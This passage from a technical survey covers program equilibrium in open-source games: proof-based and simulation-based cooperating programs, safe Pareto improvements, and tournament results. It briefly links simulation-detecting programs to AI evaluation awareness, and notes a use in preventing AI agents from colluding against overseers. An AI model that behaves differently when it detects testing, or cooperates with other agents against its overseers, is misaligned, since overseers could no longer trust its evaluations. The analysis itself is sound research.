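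The theorem identifies when information is useless, but not how much is enough. To measure this, Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, and varied the information each program had about the others. The payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers used behavioural signals, which make programs hard to tell apart if they act alike against most opponents, and syntactic signals, which do so if their code has a similar structure. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1.

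At each tested level of caution from 0.5 upwards, full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at 0.48 and every higher level. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. With a caution of 1, programs cooperated only if they were certain about their opponent, and full cooperation required full transparency.

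Cautious programs therefore need to know more before they cooperate. The exact thresholds also depend on other parts of the experiment's design. Duclaux and colleagues used only eight programs, all equally cautious, and assumed that their proof system has no short proofs that a search fails. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold at which it began. They think such measurements could be useful to people who want to prevent AI agents from cooperating with each other against their overseers.

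### A binding wrapper for opaque agents

Some agents may reveal nothing about how they work. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, ICML workshop, 2026) proposes a wrapper through which such agents declare whether they will cooperate. The declarations are binding, so nobody has to inspect an agent's code to predict its move.

In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator but is risky if the other player might defect. For games with the same payoff ordering, Ondras proved in Lean that an agent never does worse by declaring cooperation than by declaring defection, and sometimes does better. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. The result also covers games with more than two players.

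For example, a wrapper could have this effect by making every agent cooperate if all of them have declared cooperation, and making every agent defect otherwise. An agent that declares cooperation then never has to cooperate alone. The same rule would work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only possible outcomes would be that both agents get 2 or both get 1. But the wrapper would have to control the agents' moves completely, since an agent that could still defect after declaring cooperation would do so.

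The proof also assumes a trusted oracle, a component that truthfully reports what the agents have committed to. Ondras defined this assumption precisely in Lean and gave an example of a component that fails to meet it. Secure hardware and digital credentials might provide such an oracle in practice, but their design is only sketched.

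## Proof or simulation: cost, exploitability and mutual compatibility

A programmer who wants to cooperate can write a program that searches for a proof about its opponent or one that runs its opponent. Oesterheld proved in a 2022 note that programs of the two kinds can cooperate with each other, so programmers don't have to agree on a method beforehand, whereas users of CliqueBot have to agree on a text.

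### FairBot against an ε-grounded FairBot

Let A be "FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot". Let B be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever random numbers it draws". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □B → A. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of B.
2. A → B. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move.
3. □B → B. This chains the first two lines.
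4. B. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates, and its opponent cooperates too. Oesterheld explains this by comparing playing against the ε-grounded program to playing against a copy of oneself.

Most earlier work on proof-based programs had assumed deterministic opponents, so Oesterheld had to show that PA can handle a randomising one. For any string of random bits, the ε-grounded program is deterministic. It either cooperates outright or returns FairBot's move, which is always the same because FairBot uses no random numbers. Line 2 holds in both cases, so PA needs no theory of probability. It also doesn't have to prove that two ε-grounded programs halt against each other with probability 1, which would be harder.

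The pair is also an equilibrium. With the standard payoffs, no program can get more than 2 against FairBot, or against an ε-grounded FairBot whose ε is at most 1/2.

Oesterheld's note mostly ignores limits on proof length, but Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem covers them. FairBot(k) cooperates if B has a proof of at most k symbols, so the same argument gives mutual cooperation for every k above some threshold. Below the threshold, FairBot(k) defects and exploits the ε-grounded program, which still cooperates outright with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, FairBot(k) averages 1.2 and the ε-grounded program 0.9, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 2.

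### CIMCIC and PrudentBot

The note covers two more proof-based programs. CIMCIC looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, this implication is line 2, so CIMCIC cooperates without needing Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot is more difficult. It requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the test to a proof, in PA+1, that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded program does so with probability 1 − ε, so it passes if θ is at most 1 − ε. When ε is 1/8, for example, it cooperates outright for only one of the eight possible combinations of its first three random bits, so any θ up to 7/8 will do. (One proposition in the note puts the borderline case θ = 1 − ε on the side of defection, but its proof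 and the final theorem put it on the side of cooperation.)

Whether the two programs cooperate therefore still depends on both programs' settings. For example, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 defects against an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1.

PA alone can prove that the ε-grounded program passes, because the proof only has to follow what happens when the program runs DefectBot. This avoids the bounded consistency problem that a length-limited PrudentBot has with proof-based FairBots. With the relaxed test, that PrudentBot should therefore be able to cooperate with simulators even if it can't cooperate with those FairBots.

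Oesterheld's final theorem is that, for suitable ε and θ, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, the relaxed PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot is not compatible with any of them.

### What outright cooperation costs

A proof-based FairBot never cooperates with a defector if its logic is sound, but an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with one with probability ε. Its average payoff against DefectBot is therefore 1 − ε instead of 1.

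This does not upset the equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. It matters only when some opponents defect even though they would do better to cooperate. The loss is then small, and a designer can reduce it by lowering ε.

The table gives each program's average payoff when ε is 0.1 and the proof-length limit is high. "Opaque" means FairBot cannot prove anything useful about the opponent's code.

| Opponent | Proof-based FairBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
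|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 0.9 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates 90% of the time, whatever it faces | 2.8 | 1.89 |
| Opaque, always cooperates | 3 | 2 |
| Opaque, cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperates when simulated, defects in the real match | 1 | 0 |

The rows for opaque opponents illustrate Cooper and colleagues' case for simulation. FairBot gains from an opaque program that always cooperates, but only because FairBot fails to recognise it as a cooperator. Against an opaque program that rewards cooperation, FairBot loses 1 point. The ε-grounded program loses only 0.1 against each defector, so meeting one partner that rewards cooperation makes up for meeting ten defectors.

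In the third row, the opponent occasionally defects. FairBot requires proof that its opponent always cooperates, so it always defects against this one and leaves it with a payoff of 0.1. The ε-grounded program cooperates with the same opponent 91% of the time. A proof-based program can be more lenient. Critch and colleagues' version, for example, accepts a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, but its designer has to choose q in advance.

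Proof has an advantage if the designer also wants to exploit CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Filan wanted a simulator to check whether its opponent would still cooperate if the simulator defected. The simulator would have to run the opponent against a version of the simulator that defects, but that is a different program, and the opponent might treat it differently. Oesterheld replied that the question makes more sense in games where programs can run each other but not read each other's code. The simulator could then replace every call to itself with a defection and see what the opponent does.

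### Search time and running time

FairBot(k)'s exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. With a two-symbol alphabet and a limit of 100 symbols, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ texts to check, which would take a computer checking a trillion per second about 80 billion years. Each symbol added to the limit doubles the work. By contrast, two ε-grounded programs need an average of only 1/ε calls to determine each player's move.

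Filan drew the opposite comparison in the AXRP interview. He thought simulators were wasteful because proof-based programs need only the time it takes to prove Löb's theorem. This is fair if someone already has the proof, but it leaves out the time spent searching for it.

Simulation also takes more time than the number of calls suggests, because each call takes as long as the opponent takes to run. An ε-grounded program that meets FairBot(k) has to run FairBot's entire proof search, so simulation is fast only when the opponent runs quickly.

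On the other hand, simulation can settle cases that proof search may not. For example, whether a proof-based FairBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot depends on the bounded consistency problem. An ε-grounded FairBot simulates CupodTrollBot, including its proof search. The search fails, CupodTrollBot cooperates, and FairBot cooperates too. Duclaux and colleagues describe a completed simulation as a kind of proof of what the simulated program does. But written out step by step, this proof would be far longer than the k symbols that the proof-based FairBot allows.

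### Supplied proofs and automated provers

A program doesn't need to search for a proof if the opponent's author supplies one. It only has to check the proof, which is routine even at a million symbols, whereas searching all texts of that length is impossible. The program doesn't have to trust the author, because a false proof fails the check. Finding the proof becomes the job of the author, who knows the code best and can write it so that its behaviour is easy to prove.

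AI provers could do this work. AI agents wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean project, and the stage that settled the pairings has commits on only eight days. This shows that AI can now work out pairings that had confused experts, at least when the programs are short.

A Lean theorem that two programs cooperate often establishes that a proof exists in the programs' own system without giving the proof itself. For example, Duclaux and colleagues used Gödel's completeness theorem to show that FairBot(k) can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. The completeness theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't indicate how long it is. FairBot needs a written proof to check, so someone would still have to produce one.

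Replacing FairBot's exhaustive search with an AI prover would also break the compatibility proof, which relies on Löb's theorem. Line 1 of that proof, □B → A, holds because FairBot finds any proof that exists. An AI prover might miss one, so the existence of a proof would no longer guarantee cooperation. A program that defects unless its opponent supplies a proof has the same problem, because a proof may exist that the opponent doesn't send.

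A designer can close the gap by keeping the exhaustive search as a fallback. The program first checks any supplied proof, then tries the AI prover, and searches all the texts only if both fail. It makes the same moves as FairBot(k), so the old theorems still apply, and it cooperates quickly when either of the first two steps yields a valid proof. But against DefectBot no valid proof exists, so the program must still finish the whole search before defecting. To avoid this, designers would have to remove the fallback and find a new proof that programs exchanging proofs cooperate without it.

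### What each program has to trust

FairBot relies on a sound logic, a correct proof checker and an accurate formal description of how the opponent's code runs. It doesn't need to run that code, which is an advantage if the code might be malicious or never halt. Two FairBots don't need to use the same logic either. Barasz and colleagues showed that they can cooperate even when their systems contradict each other. Programs like PrudentBot are more sensitive to the choice of logic, because they need to prove what an opponent's search will fail to find. Filan pointed out that choosing too strong a system may make a program hard for others to reason about.

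An ε-grounded program needs no logic, but it relies on running the opponent faithfully and on random numbers that the opponent cannot predict. An opponent that can predict when the program will cooperate outright can defect in exactly those cases and cooperate in all others. Its average payoff is then 2 + ε, so it gains by defecting however small ε is.

Each call also has to draw a new random number. If two identical copies reused the first draw in every simulation, any chain that didn't stop at the first call would never stop.

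Both methods fail if the opponent's author swaps the program afterwards.

### Programs that detect a simulation

Against an opponent that cooperates only when it recognises a simulation, the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0, worse than the 0.9 it gets against DefectBot. Lowering ε would not help, because FairBot copies the cooperation it sees in the simulation and the opponent then defects in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues relate this to evaluation awareness in AI systems, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently.

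Imperfect detection does less damage. Suppose an opponent recognises a simulation with probability m and cooperates when it does, but defects at all other times, including in the real match. The ε-grounded program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)m, so the opponent averages

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)m].

When ε is 0.1, this exceeds 2 only if m is above 4/9, so cooperation remains the best reply as long as the opponent recognises fewer than about 44% of simulations.

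A proof-based FairBot is safe from this trick if its formal model is accurate. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates in the real match, and a sound system cannot prove this about an opponent that defects. But the model must include whatever the opponent uses to detect a simulation, such as a clock or the contents of the machine's memory. Otherwise, FairBot may prove that an idealised version of the opponent cooperates, then cooperate with a real one that defects.

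### What would settle the choice

For now, simulation is the better choice when the opponent's code runs quickly and the players can prevent that code from detecting whether it is in a simulation or the real match. Proof is more attractive when they can't prevent this, or when even rare cooperation with a defector would be very damaging. The program that chooses the move must then be simple enough for someone to supply a proof about it.

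Three kinds of evidence could change this assessment. An explicit threshold for two copies of FairBot(k), which Levine lists as an open problem, would show whether the required proofs are short enough to use. Tests on realistic software would show how often anyone can prove that it will cooperate. Designers would also need to measure how often programs detect simulations and compare that rate with limits like the 44% above.

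Filan suggested combining the methods in a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise simulates the opponent. If the logic is sound, the proof would only save time, since an opponent that provably cooperates with the program would also cooperate in a faithful simulation. Against a defector, the program would find no proof and would simulate it, so it would still cooperate with probability ε.

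## Beyond the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma: which outcomes can be reached

Barasz and colleagues left open how far their results extend to games with more players, or with several good outcomes that favor different players. Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers these games, but only with programs that require the other programs' text to match their own. Researchers later studied how many of these outcomes more robust programs can reach, and how players could settle on one of them.

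### Modal agents in other games

An early forum attempt to extend modal agents ran into a problem with matching pennies, a simple game in which Row and Column each show heads or tails. Row wins if the coins match, and otherwise Column wins. In the ordinary game, each player does best to choose at random, and each wins half the time. If the players submit modal agents instead, no equilibrium exists, even when they pick their agents at random.

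A chain of possible worlds determines a modal agent's move. As the world number rises, a boxed statement can switch from true to false but never back, so the agent's move changes only finitely often and then settles. An opponent can play, at each world, whatever beats the agent's move at the world below, and it wins once the agent has settled. A modal agent can do this only up to some fixed world N, but if N is large enough, it beats every agent on a finite list. There are only countably many modal agents, so a player who picks one at random puts nearly all the probability on a finite list. Each player can therefore find a reply that wins almost every time. They can't both win, so no pair of choices is stable.

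The problem goes away if the agents themselves randomise, based on what PA can prove about the other players' probabilities. Every game then has an equilibrium again, because each agent can ignore the others and play its part of an equilibrium of the ordinary game. If other strategies would leave everyone better off than that equilibrium, Löb's theorem lets any number of players reach the better outcome. Each player submits an agent that plays its part of the better plan if it finds a proof that all the others play theirs, and otherwise plays its equilibrium strategy. By the usual Löbian argument, they all follow the better plan. A player who deviates alone makes the others play their equilibrium strategies, and so gets no more than the equilibrium payoff.

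Mutual cooperation does not always give the players the best outcome. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 3 to 10. Two players who let a coin decide who exploits whom would average 5 each, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. Deterministic modal agents can achieve this average in equilibrium, but only if the players choose them at random from an infinite list of agents with ever higher rank. With any limit on rank, neither player can get more than 2 in equilibrium.

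### Why three players defeat the ε-grounded program

With three players, programs that simulate their opponents may fail to halt. Suppose each ε-grounded program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents, and let h be the probability that it halts. It halts if it cooperates outright or if both simulations halt, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and Cooper and colleagues showed that h can't exceed the smaller one when ε is below one half. With ε = 0.1, the program halts with probability at most 1/9.

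In some games, a program needs to simulate only one other player. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, and each defector keeps 2 for itself. A program can cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise simulate one of the other two players, chosen at random, and copy its move. If one player deviates by defecting with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). On average, the deviating player gains q from its own defection and loses 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) from the others' defections, so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3.

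This works because defection punishes everyone, so the programs don't need to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues constructed a game where they do need to know. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

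If player 2 or player 3 defects alone, the defector gets 11, a gain of 5. Retaliation by the other lowers that payoff by 3, and a fine from player 1 lowers it by another 3, so deterring a defector takes both. But when player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, the simulated player 2 may have been retaliating after simulating player 3 and seeing player 3 defect. Player 1 can't tell which of them to fine, and no rule for choosing whom to simulate solves this.

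### Programs that choose their time step first

Cooper and colleagues base their solution on the comparison between nested simulations and the rounds of a repeated game. Their program determines which round it is on before it runs anything, and ensures that the programs it simulates are on earlier rounds.

Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the count is 3. The program then simulates every program, including itself, on copies of the list with the first one, two and three numbers removed, which have counts of 2, 1 and 0. A program whose count is 0 plays its opening move without simulating any others, so the simulations in this example go at most three levels deep. They give the original program everyone's moves in each earlier round, and it chooses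 its move from this whole history. It can therefore use strategies such as grim trigger, which the earlier ε-grounded programs could not express.

The number of simulations still grows very quickly, because every simulated program runs all the others again. When at least two of the programs have ε below one half, the average running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1. Most of these simulations are duplicates, since with n players there are only n different ones per round. A program that stores and reuses each result therefore finishes in an average time that grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

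If all the programs receive the same list, their counts rise and fall together, and the match corresponds closely to a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for this case. For any number of players, the programs can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their threat value. Feasible payoffs include those from joint lotteries, so two players can use the shared numbers to toss a coin for who fights and who relinquishes, as Kalai and colleagues' devices did. A program may also have private random numbers, which it could use to disguise a deviation as bad luck. The programs therefore treat any simulated move that used private numbers as hidden, and they can punish a player for hiding a move.

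The players can create the shared list without an outside source. Each can write random bits into their own program, and the programs can combine them, as in Fortnow's lottery. But a finite string of bits sets a highest possible round, on which a program could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hoped that long strings would make this round too hard to find and too rare to matter, but left the details to later work.

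### Three pirates and a lawyer

In one example of what shared random numbers add, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

| What the pirates do | Gold pieces |
|---|---|
| All cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires a lawyer, the others cooperate | 9 for the lawyer's client, 10 for each of the others |
| At least two hire lawyers | 9 each |
| At least one defects, and at most one hires a lawyer | 14 for each of the first two defectors in numerical order, 0 for everyone else |

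Any two pirates can hold the third to 9 by hiring lawyers, so the folk theorem allows an outcome where each gets 10. With a shared list, each program cooperates if it has seen only cooperation and otherwise hires a lawyer. Suppose pirate 1 defects on some round. If the match reaches that round, it is the real one with probability ε, in which case nobody has seen the defection yet and she gains 4. With probability 1 − ε the real round comes later, when both others have seen the defection and hire lawyers, and she loses 1. She doesn't gain on average by defecting if 4ε is at most 1 − ε, that is, if ε is at most 1/5.

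Without a shared list, the programs' counts are independent, and pirate 1 can exploit this. Her program checks the first number after the one that ended the count, and defects if it is below 3/4. Removing numbers from the front of the list doesn't change that number, so in any one opponent's simulations she either always defects or never does. Each opponent therefore detects defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of whether the other opponent detects it and of whether she defects in the real match.

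Both opponents hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and she gets 9 when they do. The rest of the time she averages 13, getting 14 if she defects and 10 if she doesn't. Her overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If the others retaliate by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66 because she comes first in numerical order. These programs therefore can't sustain a payoff of 10 each.

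Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem that holds even without shared random numbers, for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, so the programs can enforce the unequal agreement in which Column cooperates three times in four, which the earlier ε-grounded programs could not. The game with fines also qualifies, and everyone cooperates in equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

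### The limits of simulation

A cleverer simulator might help the pirates, since simulating an opponent more than once helps in some games. Suppose Row has $3 and can keep it or send it to Column, which doubles it to $6. Column can be fair and return $4, or keep everything. If Row simulates Column once and sends the money only if the simulated Column is fair, Column does best by being greedy a quarter of the time, which earns it $2.25 on average instead of the $2 it would get by always being fair. If Row simulates Column twice, with independent random numbers, and requires both to be fair, Column does best by always being fair. Column's program can be fair without simulating anyone, so the process always halts.

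Cooper and colleagues proved that no such trick works for the pirates. Their theorem covers programs that use each other's code only by running it, as long as they don't punish a deviation by refusing to halt. Each program in such a match is on an implicit round, equal to the number of levels in its tree of simulations. A player can submit a program that behaves normally before round t and defects from round t onwards. Another program can detect this defection only by simulating a program on round t or later, so it must itself be on round t + 1 or later.

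Let t be the highest round that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose she defects from that round on. The others can't deter her by defecting in return, because her own defections already earn her at least 14 × 3/4 = 10.5, so they must hire lawyers. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 1 gains 4 whenever she defects and pirate 2 misses it, and loses 1 whenever he notices. To deter her, pirate 2 must notice with probability at least 3/4, so he must reach round t + 1 with at least that probability. But then pirate 2 could defect from round t + 1 on, and by the same reasoning pirate 1 would have to reach round t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

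The result limits what simulation can achieve, but not robust cooperation in general. It is an equilibrium of the pirates' game for all three to hire lawyers, so the construction of Löbian agents with a fallback applies directly. Each pirate's program cooperates if it proves that the other two cooperate, and otherwise hires a lawyer. If pirate 1 has any chance of defecting, neither of the others finds a proof, both hire lawyers, and she gets 9. Provided that the programs can find the proofs, proof search reaches an outcome that simulation can't reach without shared random numbers. Exactly which outcomes simulators can reach on their own is still open.

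### Safe Pareto improvements

The more outcomes a folk theorem allows, the harder it is to choose one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) illustrates this with Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve, and disaster follows if both dare. Agreeing to toss a coin for who swerves looks fair, but if each player expects the other to swerve anyway, each expects to lose by accepting.

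In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for agreements that make nobody worse off however the players would otherwise have played. In their Demand Game, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. An unarmed country facing an armed one gets −5 and its opponent gets 5, so raising an army is better whatever the other country does. If both are armed and both demand the desert, they fight and get −5 each. The countries leave these choices to delegates, Alice and Bob, whose judgement they trust but can't predict.

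The countries agree that neither will raise an army. They also instruct their delegates to treat both sides demanding the desert as the disaster it would have been with armies.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates pursue | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
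| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices, but a clash no longer leads to war. The false payoffs are essential because with the true ones, both delegates would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. Aliceland would then be worse off if Bob would have backed down in the original game, giving it 2.

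Each country submits a program that gives these instructions if the other country's program is analogous, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that such programs form a program equilibrium if the delegates' default play gives each country at least its threat value.

The argument rests on two assumptions about the delegates:

- They never choose a move that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such moves from the game doesn't change how they play the rest.
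- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves.

The second assumption fails if delegates rely on labels to coordinate, as people do when they pick a prominent meeting place. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should count as part of the game, so two games with different contexts are not the same. The assumption then holds but applies to fewer games, because an unarmed standoff and an armed one feel very different to human delegates. The first assumption fails if the delegates can make commitments of their own or play repeatedly, since a normally inferior move may then be useful as a promise.

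Finding a safe improvement of this kind is computationally hard in general (NP-complete). It becomes easy if the delegates can play a token game, in which they write down symbolic moves and the players have agreed beforehand what each combination means. Sauerberg and Oesterheld added payments between the players. In their version of Chicken, Column can also concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column would normally never concede, because swerving is always better.

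| | Chicken | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Row dares, Column swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Row swerves, Column dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Row writes "dare" and Column writes "swerve", for example, Column actually concedes and Row pays Column 3, leaving Row with 5 and Column with 3. Every payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same and nobody is ever worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also showed that if players can bet with outsiders on the token game's result, safe improvements exist in nearly every game where the players' interests are not completely opposed.

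Two related papers from 2025 relax other parts of the setting. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* considers someone who chooses which game others will play, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* uses commitments that players can verify afterwards.

### Private information

So far, Aliceland and Bobbesia have known each other's payoffs, but real opponents often don't. Suppose the two countries dispute 10 units of oil revenue. The winner of a war would take all of it, but fighting would cost each side 2. Aliceland is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance, and only Aliceland knows which. After costs, a strong Aliceland expects 6 from war and a weak one expects 0. If Bobbesia offers 6, it always gets peace and keeps 4. If it offers nothing, a weak Aliceland gives in and a strong one fights, so Bobbesia averages 5. Bobbesia therefore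 offers nothing, and half the time the two fight a war even though both would expect to do better under some peaceful split.

A strong Aliceland could prove its strength by disclosing its plans, but the plans might also show Bobbesia how to win. Aliceland would therefore want to disclose them only to an opponent already committed to a peaceful deal. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023), programs can commit to reveal private information on condition that the others make matching commitments, and a version of the full folk theorem holds.

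As Cooper and colleagues describe them, these programs resemble ε-grounded FairBots, but each one simulates all the others, carries out its part of an agreement instead of simply cooperating, and punishes any deviating player as severely as possible. A shared random device makes all the simulated programs at the same depth stop together, so the simulations halt even with more than two players. The programs also report their exact probabilities instead of a single random move, so one simulation of each opponent is enough to detect a deviation. This makes the construction simpler than Cooper and colleagues' own, but it assumes more about what programs can observe.

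*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments of this kind require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. This is especially awkward for a program that discloses its owner's secrets conditionally, because it must read those secrets while keeping them hidden from everyone who inspects its code.

### Renegotiation between confident players

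Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that the countries can't or won't put probabilities on what their delegates will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers players who do assign probabilities to what the other player's program will do, and who may be wrong. In the paper's example, two people let programs arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. If each person is confident that the other will yield, each submits a program that accepts only that person's favourite slot, and they don't meet.

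A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. It checks whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If both rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, it plays its part of the improvement. In every other case it plays its default. For example, two such programs might both have a rule that replaces any clash between their defaults with a meeting in slot 3.

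DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that no player expects to lose by adding renegotiation to their program, as long as they are certain that opponents won't punish them for it. Renegotiation need not weaken a player's bargaining position, because the program's default stays the same and the result changes only when both players gain.

### The bargaining problem one level up

In all these schemes, there may be several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer raised this objection themselves. Suppose the Demand Game had a further unarmed option under which Aliceland would annex the desert peacefully if both countries demanded it. Aliceland would prefer an agreement that used this option, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one. If each insists on its preferred agreement, they are back to the default and may go to war.

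Their main reply is that a player can accept whichever safe improvement the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is available. Such a player gives up any say in the choice but usually still gains, because avoiding the war benefits everyone. They also suggest that players of a symmetric game would naturally settle on a symmetric improvement. The first suggestion protects a player who is willing to yield, but each country would rather be the one that demands. The new disagreement is therefore still a game of Chicken, though its worst outcome is only the old default.

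DiGiovanni and colleagues offered a partial solution that doesn't require either player to yield completely. Each program announces a set of improvements it would accept, and this set may depend on the opponent's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. Otherwise, the defaults stand.

They proved that players can expect to lose nothing by making their sets large enough to guarantee each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example this minimum is 1 for both, so at worst the players end up with the equivalent of slot 3. Suppose the programs would otherwise fail to agree. If player 1 adds an outcome that gives player 2 only 1, player 2 has no reason to become more demanding, since every efficient outcome gives player 2 at least that much. If player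 1 also offered outcomes that gave player 2 more, player 2 might stop accepting slot 1, player 1's favourite. The sets have to depend on the opponent's program so that player 1 can add the outcome only where nothing better was available.

The guarantee holds only if players are certain that opponents won't punish these additions, and if they all use the same rule for selecting from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argued that nobody has a reason to prefer one rule to another, so agreeing on a rule is like agreeing on a programming language. That removes the conflict of interest but brings back a weakness of CliqueBot, because the programs have to recognise each other as following a common template. Two communities that design different templates will get only their defaults.

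The guaranteed minimum may also be very low. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that it can't be raised in general, because there are always beliefs under which the players get no more than this. In the full Demand Game, an armed country that invades an unarmed one gets 5 and its victim gets −5. This is efficient, since no other outcome gives the invader as much. By DiGiovanni and colleagues' definition, the minimum is therefore −5 for each country, the same as in a war. If the countries consider only the armed options, the minimum rises to 0.

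## Which programs are chosen when many are on offer

Two FairBots are in equilibrium, but so are two DefectBots, and the theorems don't determine which pair to expect. A player free to submit any program may never choose FairBot, or may choose it and later drop it.

### The 2013 tournament

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports the scores of 21 programs that LessWrong members wrote for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. It played one round against every other entry, with the standard payoffs, and the highest total won half a bitcoin. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector.

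No program achieved mutual cooperation in all 20 of its matches, which would have scored 40. The table shows some of the scores, along with averages from a participant who ran the whole tournament another 100 times.

| Entry | What the program did | Score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, 50% each way | 38 | 32.03 |
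| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, 50% each way | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponents, then defected against all of them | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponents and usually copied them | 34 | 34.37 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | About 26.1 each |

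The top three entries ignored the source code. Luck helped them, since each pair of programs played only once. Margaret Sy's program could be expected to cooperate in about four of its 20 matches but did so in only one. The three CooperateBots made identical moves but finished up to four points apart, because some of their opponents chose at random. In the reruns, the two programs with the best averages had defected against almost everyone.

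Defection scored well because so many entries did not punish it. A constant defector gets 1 from each opponent, plus 2 for each one that cooperates, so selbram's score of 34 means that seven opponents cooperated. A participant who read the code of those seven found that five would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. selbram had intended the program to copy opponents that simulated it properly, not to defect constantly, and had expected many more such opponents.

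None of the entries described in the discussion searched for proofs. The closest was a variation on PrudentBot by the user nshepperd, which ran its opponents instead of proving anything about them. nshepperd had removed the test that would have made it defect against CooperateBot, in case other programs punished it for doing so. The program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that was running a simulation, and it scored 25.

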